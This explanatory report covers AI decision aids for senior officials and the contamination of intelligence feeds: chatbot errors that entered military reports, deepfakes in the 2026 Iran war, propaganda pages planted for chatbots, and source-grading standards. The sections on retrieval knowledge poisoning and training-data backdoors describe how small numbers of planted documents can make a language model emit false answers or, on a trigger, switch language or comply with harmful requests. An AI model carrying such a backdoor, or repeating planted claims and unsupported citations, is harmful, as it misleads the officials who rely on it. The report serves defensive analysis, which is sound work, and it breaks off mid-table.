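# AI decision support for senior officials when intelligence feeds are contaminated

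## How intelligence reaches a leader in a crisis and where AI tools come in

Intelligence is information that a state gathers and interprets so that its leaders can make decisions about things they cannot observe themselves. In *ai and expertise*, an article on the CIA's website, Martin describes this as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. For example, case officers recruit someone who can sit in on another government's deliberations when a president cannot, and satellites photograph enemy missile sites that military planners cannot visit.

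Governments have recently begun to delegate some of the interpretation of intelligence a second time, to software. An AI decision aid is a program that sorts, summarises, assesses or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. In 2026 American analysts and commanders are using such programs in a war, and a president has reportedly asked a chatbot about a military operation. Reports, images and web text have also become easy to fabricate. An official who acts on a tool's conclusions may be relying on fabricated material and may have no way to tell from the conclusions alone.

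### The path of a report

Intelligence services describe their work as a cycle. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) divides the British version into four parts: tasking, collection, all-source assessment and dissemination. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, one of the bodies that write assessments for ministers, commissioned the study with GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency.

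Suppose ministers fear an attack by a neighbouring state. Tasking turns that fear into answerable questions, such as which brigades have left barracks or what the neighbour's president has told the generals. The intelligence agencies then collect information. One runs a human source in the defence ministry, another intercepts radio traffic, and others study satellite pictures or trawl social media. Each of these streams is a feed. Collection typically produces a single item from a single source, such as one agent's word that a missile brigade moved on Tuesday.

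All-source analysts, who in Britain work in separate assessment bodies, compare that item with everything else the government holds on the question. They add their professional judgement, point out the gaps and write an assessment, which goes to the decision-makers on paper or through a briefer. According to Hughes and colleagues, the decision-makers include the most senior civil servants and the ministers who attend the National Security Council, up to the prime minister. Their decisions include whether to authorise military action. The four activities overlap in practice, and people at each stage keep going back to one another with questions.

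A false item is most likely to be caught at the assessment stage, when someone compares it with material from other sources. The agent's report about the brigade may seem plausible by itself but very odd next to a picture of the brigade's launchers still parked in their sheds.

A crisis leaves less time to assess intelligence before it reaches a leader. Officials send an alarming report straight to the top because nobody wants to be blamed for holding it back, and the assessment arrives afterwards or not at all. In targeting, commanders shorten the process on purpose. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The software saves time in moving and sorting the material,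 but people may not use that time to question it.

### What the tools do at each stage

In the example, the agencies may record far more conversations in a day than their linguists could hear in a month. A triage tool scores each conversation for likely relevance and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of an analyst's queue. No one will ever listen to most of the rest. Transcription and translation tools turn foreign speech into text that the analyst can read, and image-recognition tools pick out vehicles in satellite pictures. According to Hughes and colleagues, a 2020 review by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, put these uses among its priorities for AI in intelligence analysis, along with software that looks for patterns in one person's behaviour.

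Tools further along the path produce conclusions. A summary tool condenses forty reports on the neighbour's army into a page. A drafting tool writes the paragraphs of the assessment. An assessment tool answers the ministers' question, perhaps with a probability that the attack will come within the week, and a recommendation tool proposes what to do. Kahn and colleagues write that military systems can now help generate possible courses of action, as well as help with more routine tasks such as routing forces and allocating supplies.

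One program may do all of these tasks, and a user can move between them in a single conversation by asking for a summary, then whether the neighbour will attack, then how to respond. Each step makes a false item harder to trace. A linguist can check a suspect translation by replaying the recording, but someone checking a suspect recommendation has to work back through the assessment and the summary before reaching the report that caused it.

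Many of the newer tools run on language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train a language model on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and the resulting system can summarise, translate, answer questions and draft. The trained model has no record of which documents its knowledge came from, and that knowledge stops at the date training ended. To answer questions about this morning's reports, a service therefore adds retrieval, in which a search finds documents that fit the question, the program copies their text into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. The user gets a current answer, often with references to follow up. The search selects documents for relevance, so it can return a forged report about the missile brigade as readily as a genuine one.

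### What is in use in 2026

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Accounts differ over how far the software worked alone. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no person was involved in the writing, whereas Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports Ellis as saying only that AI generated the report. Neither article identifies the report's subject or readers, so it is unclear whether it was a routine digest or a judgement that somebody might act on.

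According to Semafor, the CIA plans to put AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. They would help with triage, flag trends, draft key judgements and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards, its rules for sound analysis. Within a decade, the agency plans for officers to manage teams of AI agents. Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* adds that people would stay in the process. But key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment, and may be all that a hurried minister reads, so software that writes the first draft of them does a good part of the thinking.

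The agency has since gone further and reorganised its technology and acquisition directorates around AI and quantum computing, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes its director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the CIA could not wait for a "risk-free approach" to new technology because none exists.

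The armed forces have moved faster. Their main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines separate data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up the choice of targets. Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) say that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. They also credit it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Kahn and colleagues note that before the Iran war, an Army corps with twenty people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed over two thousand during the invasion of Iraq.

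These figures measure speed and output. They do not show how many of the 13,000 were the right targets, so they are not evidence that the tool copes well with bad data. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A single shared picture is convenient, but a false item that gets into it may reach everyone at once, with no separate system left to check it against.

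Language models are in use in the same war. *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran* (Fields, 2026) reports a sworn statement from June 2026 in which the AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited a government version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley listed synthesizing and generating reports among its functions. The administration was using the statement to defend an xAI data centre against a pollution lawsuit, so it had a strong reason to make the model sound indispensable. For office work, the Pentagon has GenAI.mil, a general chatbot platform with 1.5 million users. Officials there have boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

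Other countries have their own systems. Kahn and colleagues mention Ukraine's Delta, which combines battlefield sensor data, and Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which produced targeting recommendations in Gaza.

### Tools for analysts and tools that leaders query themselves

The CIA's AI co-workers are tools for analysts, whose job is to check whatever the tools produce. Hughes and colleagues hold that the body producing an assessment remains responsible for weighing the accuracy and error rates of any AI used in it. When a leader queries an AI tool directly, no analyst checks the answer before the leader reads it.

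The best-known instance comes from a *Time* account quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026). According to that account, President Trump spent hours questioning Grok in the Oval Office in December 2025, during a visit from Musk. One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present recalled Grok answering that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

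AFP's *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. The account of the exchange rests on one official's memory. Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House in October 2026 to preserve all such conversations as presidential records. They also requested a briefing on what happens to the data, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. An official told Politico that the administration keeps every record the law requires.

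Still, the question put to Grok was a typical one for all-source analysts, who would have had to say what they did not know about Venezuelan opinion and how confident they were in the rest of their assessment. A single answer that events seem to confirm is very weak evidence that the next one will be right, though that kind of experience leads people to trust a tool.

Maven blurs the division because commanders look at its screens alongside their staffs. It matters whether someone with the skill and time has examined the output before the person with authority acts on it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor (2026) interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, doubts that operators have enough time, calling the windows in which they can review a target "exceedingly small". A nominal check is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to rely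 on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants.

### Contamination, ordinary error and missing information

A feed is contaminated when it contains material that is fabricated, planted or wrongly generated, such as a forged order, a staged photograph or a false claim generated by a chatbot. Genuine reports that are out of date and gaps in the information do not count as contamination.

An incident from the spring of 2026 shows that intelligence can be contaminated without an enemy's involvement. During the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but stopped when officials worked out that an analyst's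 chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of the four anonymous sources behind the story called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest.

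If that is right, the manifest may have been genuine. At the analyst's desk, the only error was a misreading of a document, which a second look could have corrected. Once the misreading went out as an intelligence report, every recipient's feed contained a claim that no agent, intercept or satellite had supplied, in the same format as claims that did come from such sources.

The strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, on the first day of the war, was probably a different kind of failure. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings, but media reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, O'Connor writes. Outdated intelligence is an ordinary error, in which a record was presumably true when somebody made it but nobody updated it when the facts changed. Missing information is simpler still. If the missile brigade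 in the example moves at night under radio silence and no agent sees it go, the feeds are incomplete but contain nothing false.

The right response depends on whether the intelligence is incomplete, outdated or contaminated. Collecting more fills gaps and updates old information. But collecting more from a contaminated feed can make things worse, because whoever planted one report can plant others that agree with it. An analyst who mistakes a planted report for an incomplete one will look for the missing details, and may well find planted ones.

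### The case for using AI at all

A service could avoid some of these dangers by not using AI, but Hughes and colleagues argue that this is also risky. British standards require analysts to cover the available material comprehensively, and there is now more of it than people can read, so an assessment body that refuses AI may be breaking the standard and may miss a real warning. The heads of GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee make the same point in the study's foreword, describing the problem as "drowning in data". A genuine intercept that announces an attack is useless if nobody reads it, and the resulting deaths are no less serious than if a forgery had misled the government.

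The reasoning for using AI tools is stronger than the estimates of their benefit. Hughes and colleagues repeat an American estimate of more than 45 days saved per analyst each year, but the consultancy Deloitte produced it in 2019, before today's language models existed. Another argument for AI is competition with rivals. Ellis called AI vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, a reform proposal by the former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier, warns that without change the American services could become obsolete before they realize it.

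Critics of the Iran campaign mostly accept that the tools are useful but object to how the military uses them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* acknowledges that AI sped up operations but insists that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm had often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody will check the AI's answer afterwards.

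The volume of intelligence is a strong reason to use AI for triage and translation, where there is too much for people to get through and an analyst can still open the original. It is a much weaker reason to use AI to draft key judgements or recommend a response, because no government has more decisions to make than its officials can consider. The British officials in the study by Hughes and colleagues made a similar distinction. They had more confidence in AI to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they trusted its findings more when sources that did not depend on AI supported them.

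## How false material enters the feeds

People still lie to case officers, which is the oldest way for false material to enter a feed. But deceivers no longer need an agent. They can post a synthetic video, fill the web with articles for chatbots to find, or get a document into the store that an AI tool searches. False material also sometimes enters by mistake, as when the chatbot misread the Chinese ship's manifest. Intelligence services do not publish how often planted material fools them, so most measurements come from public chatbots, laboratory models and fact-checkers.

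### Fabricators and deliberate deception

Suppose a neighbouring government wants ministers to think that its missile brigade is moving. It can pass a story to a man it knows to be an agent, have officers discuss the move on a line it knows to be tapped, or park dummy launchers where a satellite will photograph them. Each lie enters the feeds as an ordinary agent's report, intercept or picture. Such feeds are valued mainly because the people under observation supposedly do not know about them, and the deception exploits that assumption.

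Other fabricators act on their own, for money, asylum or revenge. The best known is the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whose made-up account of mobile weapons laboratories became part of the American case for war in 2003.

Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, acknowledges that deception is old, citing the Trojan horse, but argues that fakes are now more realistic and that people can make more of them at short notice. The article also summarises Polina Sinovets's account of a Russian campaign in October 2022. According to Sinovets, Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to promote the allegation that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. Russia was trying to withdraw 20,000 to 30,000 troops from part of the Kherson region at the time. Sinovets thinks Putin wanted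 to intimidate Ukraine and its allies, and to justify in advance a possible Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Even an official who disbelieved the allegation could be alarmed by it, because they would have to ask why Russia was making it.

False images can also arrive under the name of a reputable agency. Several pictures of the 2026 Iran war that were very probably AI-generated reached *Der Spiegel* and other German outlets through photo agencies, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. An agency called SalamPix supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, and they then entered German image databases. An editor who checked the sender would have found a French photo agency. An Iranian photographer admitted to submitting images from a platform of Iran's Revolutionary Guards without labelling them.

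### Synthetic video, audio and satellite images

The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the Iran war in its first two weeks, The Decoder reports. They included explosions in Tel Aviv that never happened and protesting soldiers who do not exist. The analytics firm Cyabra found that most of the AI fakes served pro-Iranian propaganda. Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Iran released some AI imagery through state-affiliated channels. These fakes typically look like a bystander's phone clip and rely on people's habit of treating a picture as proof.

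The count covers only the fakes that journalists caught, so the number of better ones that went undetected is unknown. Many of those caught were crude. The Times noted that real combat footage is usually distant and dark, whereas the fakes showed mushroom clouds and glowing missiles.

Synthetic material can also come from an official source. The Israeli prime minister's account posted a 72-second video in which Benjamin Netanyahu appeared to urge Iranians, in Farsi, to overthrow their government. Netanyahu does not speak Farsi, and Spanish fact-checkers found that the audio was AI-generated, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. An analyst who discarded the clip as fake would have missed a real message from the Israeli government.

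Fake satellite pictures are a newer problem. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) observes that social media users have become better at spotting doctored photos of celebrities, but few people know what a damaged radar station should look like from orbit. The Tehran Times, which is close to the Iranian regime, published an AI-manipulated Google Earth picture as a satellite image of a destroyed American radar installation in Qatar. Some forgeries are careless. One had gibberish coordinates embedded in it, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Fake Satellite Images Fuel Misinformation In US-Iran War*, and AFP found an invisible Google watermark. Some accounts also pose as independent investigators and present such images as their own findings.

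Real satellite images became scarcer at the same time. Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, extended the delay on its high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, The Decoder reports. A second company, Vantor, blocked images of American and allied bases. The United States could still take images with its own satellites, but a smaller government that buys them commercially may have faced much the same limits as the journalists.

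Synthetic media was a minor part of the problem in the clash between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM (2025) published 101 fact-checks in the period, 69 of them about the conflict. Nearly two-thirds of the 101 dealt with old or unrelated material, and only 13 involved AI. After the first Indian air strikes, Pakistan's military shared footage that had already circulated in reports about a 2023 Israeli strike on Gaza. Television channels showed it, and several outlets, including AFP, later had to retract it, according to Aaj News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war*. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) found coordinated campaigns on both sides, with video-game footage passed off as air victories and major Indian channels presenting unverified claims as breaking news.

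There were few AI fakes, but some were convincing. Nighat Dad, who founded a digital-rights group in Pakistan, described one deepfake with nearly perfect lip movements. RNZ (2025) reported that only the dialect of Urdu and some mispronounced words gave it away, and that it got into mainstream news debates before anyone debunked it. A foreign analyst working from a machine translation would have missed both clues.

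The Times counted only AI fakes, so its total cannot show what share of the false material was AI-generated. AI fakes may have overtaken recycled footage between 2025 and 2026, but old footage has a lasting advantage for a deceiver because the footage itself is real and only the caption is false.

### Web text planted for chatbots to repeat

A chatbot with web search answers from whatever pages the search returns, much as an intelligence service's retrieval tool answers from its documents. Anyone who publishes a false claim often enough, on sites that look like ordinary newspapers, has a fair chance of supplying some of those pages. The Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin sites, published 6.3 million articles repeating 115 false claims in 2025, according to *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* by Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), who work for NewsGuard, which rates news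 sites and audits chatbots. The tactic exploits the way search picks pages for relevance, whether or not they are true. When a chatbot draws on one of these pages, the user sees the false claim as a fluent sentence with a reference. Articles that denounce the network may also help it, because their links can push its sites up the search rankings.

NewsGuard has run most of the audits, and the recent results are better than the earlier ones. In mid-July 2026 it worked with the American broadcaster NPR on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They asked six popular chatbots with web access two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. On average the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. When asked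 why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, for instance, all six pointed out that the premise was wrong; Russia had shelled it.

NPR counted muddled answers as failures too, so presumably fewer than a quarter of the answers were wrong throughout. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but search engines' AI summaries did worse than those results. An official who switches from a search engine to a chatbot is therefore not obviously worse off, at least on stories of this kind.

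*As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a similar failure rate of 24 percent for ten Western chatbots on pro-China claims. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 percent of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal counts as a failure to debunk, but it does much less harm to a decision than a confident falsehood.

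Refusals also complicate a much-quoted NewsGuard finding from August 2025, that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year before. Over the same year, The Decoder reported, their refusals fell from 31 percent to zero as developers added live web search. If the remaining answers were all debunks, the debunk rate also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Among the questions the chatbots actually answered, the false share rose from about 26 to 35 percent, a real deterioration but much less than the near doubling in the overall rate. Web search let the chatbots answer more questions, but it also let planted pages into their answers.

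Some of the audits are too small to show a trend. In late April 2026, Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Anthropic's Claude with questions that typical users might ask. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers and pro-Iranian claims in 4 of 20. All three pro-Kremlin answers cited Russian state-affiliated media, and Marchl and colleagues read the Russian result as a sign that Claude had become more vulnerable. But 3 of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3 and 38 percent. NPR's July data support the narrower point that state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed than in those where it succeeded.

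In one of the false stories, a fake video with the logo of the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France were staying there illegally. In April Claude presented this as the magazine's own reporting and cited a Pravda site. In July Meta AI also attributed the claim to *Le Point*, and did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. A minister short of time might well have stopped reading before then.

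It is hard to say how far these rates apply to a crisis. The auditors chose questions to catch the chatbots out, and Google objected that such queries are rare, so the failure rate on everyday questions is probably lower. But NewsGuard had already debunked every story it tested, and the chatbots could presumably find a published correction for many of them. In the first hours of a crisis, there may be no correction. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher in Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The failure rate on questions about an attack that supposedly began an hour ago could easily be higher than one in four.

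The language of the question also affects a model's answer. According to NPR, a study in *Nature* found that models answered more favourably about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English, and that the same pattern held for other countries with little media freedom. The NPR test was entirely in English, but analysts who follow a foreign government often work in its language.

### Poisoned documents in retrieval stores and training data

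Even if a government's AI tool never searches the open web, it usually searches a store of reports and other documents, and an attacker can plant false documents there. Computer scientists call this knowledge poisoning. *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies a restricted version in which the attacker can plant only one document per question and wants the model to give a particular false answer.

For the attack to succeed, the search must return the planted document, and the model must then adopt its claim over what the genuine documents say. If the search returned the document 90 percent of the time and the model adopted the claim in half of those cases (invented numbers), the user would get the false answer 45 percent of the time. A defender can lower either figure, but filtering documents by appearance is a poor way to do it because attackers design them to look relevant, fluent and plausible. *RAGSentinel*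 (2026) points out that a defence that examines only the surface of the text relies on the features the attacker controls.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a planted document, unlike a lie in a single conversation, can affect every later query until someone removes it. Once in the store, it looks like any other file, and whoever planted it exploits the assumption that everything there has already passed some check.

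These are laboratory studies, and breaking into a classified store would be much harder than adding a file to a test collection. But an attacker may not need to break in, because an intelligence service fills its store from its feeds. If the neighbouring government gets a false report to an agent, the service may file it there itself. The AI system can then retrieve the agent's story about the missile brigade months later to answer someone else's question.

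False material can also enter earlier, through training data, much of which developers gather from the public web. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, aiming to create a backdoor, so that the model would behave normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

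The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. If an attacker had needed to supply 0.1 percent of the text, as was previously assumed, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

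The result suggests that size alone does not protect a model, but it does not show that 250 web pages can make a model believe in a fictitious missile brigade. Gibberish is easy to notice, though in smaller experiments the researchers also got models to switch from English to German and to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. None of these experiments planted a false belief about the world. That is probably harder, because a claim about a real army competes with everything else people have written about it, while a rare trigger phrase has no competition in the training data. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the German backdoor, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

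For a crisis tool, the more realistic worry is a backdoor, a hidden fault that normal testing can miss because the model behaves properly whenever the trigger is absent. The tool could pass every test in peacetime and then fail when an adversary's text containing the trigger arrived in the feed.

### AI output that comes back as a source

As with the Chinese ship, a chatbot's mistake became intelligence in Britain when West Midlands Police included an invented football match in the intelligence behind a ban on visiting fans. Neither case required an adversary, and the next reader had no reason to suspect that part of the report came from a chatbot.

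Small errors can also enter when someone copies claims from an AI summary into a briefing. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

Propagandists can lengthen the loop by using generative AI to write articles that other AI tools may then find. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has increased its output this way. In the audit *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), the leading chatbots repeated false stories from Russian sites posing as local American newspapers in about a third of their responses, and cited those sites as authorities. One model can write an article, a second can cite it, and an analyst can paste the second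 model's answer into a report that a third summarises, without anyone having read the original article.

### What is known to have reached officials

Nearly all this evidence concerns the public. One post claiming that Iran had sunk the American aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln had 8 million views by 2 March 2026, according to PolitiFact, but the view count does not show whether anyone in a government acted on it.

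President Trump saw such material himself. On 16 March he told reporters that Iran had shown the Abraham Lincoln on fire and that he had called "the General" to ask about it. The general replied that nobody had fired even a bullet at the ship, according to the transcript in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2026). Trump called this "my first glimpse of AI". He did not say where he had seen the pictures; Coast FM's *Trump fooled by fake AI video* (2026) presumes it was on social media. One phone call was enough to correct the fake, but if it did come from social media, it had reached the president without any analyst checking it.

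Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, apparently made no such call. During the 2025 crisis, he cited a Daily Telegraph article in the Senate describing Pakistan's air force as the king of the skies, but the newspaper never published it, according to Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. The image of the front page may have been made with AI, according to Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online*. There is no sign that the fake article changed a military decision. Of the cases on record, only the Chinese ship led forces to prepare for action, and that case began with an AI error, not planted material.

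Leaders can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss true reports as false. Trump said that Iran's "kamikaze" boats did not exist. *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026) reported that Reuters had verified images from the Iraqi port of Basra in which explosive-laden Iranian boats appear to attack two fuel tankers. At least one crew member died. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, likewise found people dismissing authentic photographs as fakes during the Iran–Israel war of June 2025. A leader who has just learned how convincing fakes can be may be quicker to reject a true report, especially an unwelcome one.

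These few cases are weak evidence of how often contamination reaches officials, because governments have good reasons to keep others secret. The Chinese ship case became public only because four people talked to reporters.

### Herbert Lin's scenarios and the sceptical reply

Real cases are scarce, so much of the argument about nuclear war relies on imagined ones. Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford, describes three in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). One concerns Taiwan, another a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and the third a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe. The Bulletin calls all three hypothetical but plausible.

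The scenarios start from the fact that language models produce convincing text in enormous volumes and need little expertise to use, which increases the number of possible deceivers. AI then contributes to escalation by shaping what each side perceives. It contaminates intelligence and disrupts nuclear signalling, the words and movements nuclear-armed states use to show one another their intentions. This gives analysts more false leads to chase and leaves leaders less time. The NATO case is perhaps the most believable, because troops really do move during an exercise, and a forged order would only have to change what their movement seemed to mean.

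*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that existing systems could cause this without anyone's malice, by flooding decision-makers with information in a crisis and worsening their ordinary blind spots. Herbert Lin goes further in a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026). He claims that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. The public record does not support that claim. In the one well-documented case of a president looking at a synthetic attack, the president immediately accepted the military's word.

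Sceptics can build on that case. States have faced forged orders and double agents for centuries, and they can check what appears on social media against classified channels. A fake that fools millions of people may be exposed by a question to the officer in charge. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the danger lies with people rather than software. This is a weaker objection to Herbert Lin than it sounds, because AI also does its damage in these scenarios by misleading people.

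Officials can use classified channels to check reports about their own forces. The general could find out whether the Abraham Lincoln was burning because it was an American ship with an American crew. But the hardest questions in a crisis are usually about the other side, such as whether North Korea is fuelling a missile or a neighbour's brigade has orders to fire. To answer those, officials have to rely on agents, intercepts and satellite pictures, and an adversary who knows about these channels can plant false material in them too.

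## Grading a source and the information it gives

Intelligence services guard against planted reports with written rules that require analysts to tell readers where each claim came from and how far to trust it. The American rules are public and detailed, so they are a convenient standard for judging an AI decision aid.

### The American rules for analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out nine tradecraft standards in its directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203. Analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain the uncertainty in their main judgements using a fixed scale of probability terms, and distinguish information from assumptions and judgements. They should consider alternative explanations, address what matters to the customer, argue clearly and logically,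 and explain any change from earlier judgements. They should also make accurate judgements and use visual material where it helps.

The standard on source quality may require analysts to consider a source's accuracy, access, expertise, motive and bias, the age of the information, and "possible denial and deception". If an agent reports that the neighbour's missile brigade has moved, the analyst would tell the reader whether the agent saw it leave or only heard about it, what the agent gains by talking, and whether the neighbour's security service might be controlling the agent.

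Fluent prose can easily make it hard to tell information, assumptions and judgements apart. "The agent says the brigade left on Tuesday" is information, "the agent has no reason to lie" is an assumption, and "the neighbour is preparing to attack" is a judgement. ODNI wants analysts to state an assumption openly when their argument depends on it, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. A minister could then see at once that the forecast of an attack no longer holds if the agent is a double agent. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot's reading of the manifest was a judgement, but the people who received the report seem to have taken it for information.

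A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, applies the principle by requiring analysts to add a source reference citation whenever the text names a source or a judgement depends on one. Each citation is a numbered endnote with the report's originator, date and classification, and an identifier that lets a reader find it. The citation should point to the most original usable source, so an analyst who learned about the brigade from a daily digest should cite the agent's report and not the digest.

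The citation also includes a source descriptor, a short passage on what makes the source more or less believable, unless the main text already has one. For an intelligence report, the descriptor must come from the report itself, and an analyst who changes it substantially must say so and explain why. A drafting tool that turned "a clerk who heard it from a driver" into "a well-placed source" would break this rule. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary statement on all the sources together, which should mention any that corroborate or contradict one another.

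In a crisis, an agency with no time to add the sourcing may send the product without it and reissue a complete version within 30 days. By then, the sourcing will often be too late to matter. Software could help, because copying identifiers and descriptors between documents is clerical work that a program can do in seconds.

### Citing a machine

Neither directive explains how to cite a chatbot. ODNI addressed this in ICS 206-01, a standard dated 2 December 2024 that covers public information, commercial data and the intelligence that analysts produce from them. According to Pangea Research, which publishes guides to intelligence work, the standard treats an AI tool as a source whose limits the reader needs to know. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists what analysts must document: the tool's name, the model version and settings, the origin of the training data, and performance figures such as precision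 (the share of the tool's results that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it finds).

Precision and recall suit an image classifier tested on thousands of pictures of launchers, but they are much harder to supply for a language model's answer to a one-off question. In *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for generative AI, which gives the platform's name and the prompt, a request for a report on the city of Beijing. The descriptor shows that a machine produced the text and what the analyst asked for, but not whether anyone checked the result. Even so, if the report about the ship had included a similar descriptor, commanders would have known that the nuclear cargo was a chatbot's interpretation.

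The rule on resold data may do more against contamination. Pangea Research explains that when a provider is not the original source, the citation should give the data's creator or owner, its location and any changes to it. An analyst who followed this rule could not have cited only the French photo agency that passed on SalamPix's pictures from Iran. Under ICS 206-01, agencies should also share as little "unevaluated" open-source data as possible, Federal News Network reports. But the standard covers public and commercial material, so it does not seem to apply to a tool that summarises agents' reports.

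### Letters for sources and numbers for reports

NATO forces also use a two-character grade, which is quicker to read than descriptors. British naval intelligence devised the system during the Second World War, so people also call it the Admiralty Code. The letter grades source reliability, meaning how trustworthy the source has proved in the past. The number grades information credibility, meaning how believable this report is given everything else known.

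| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
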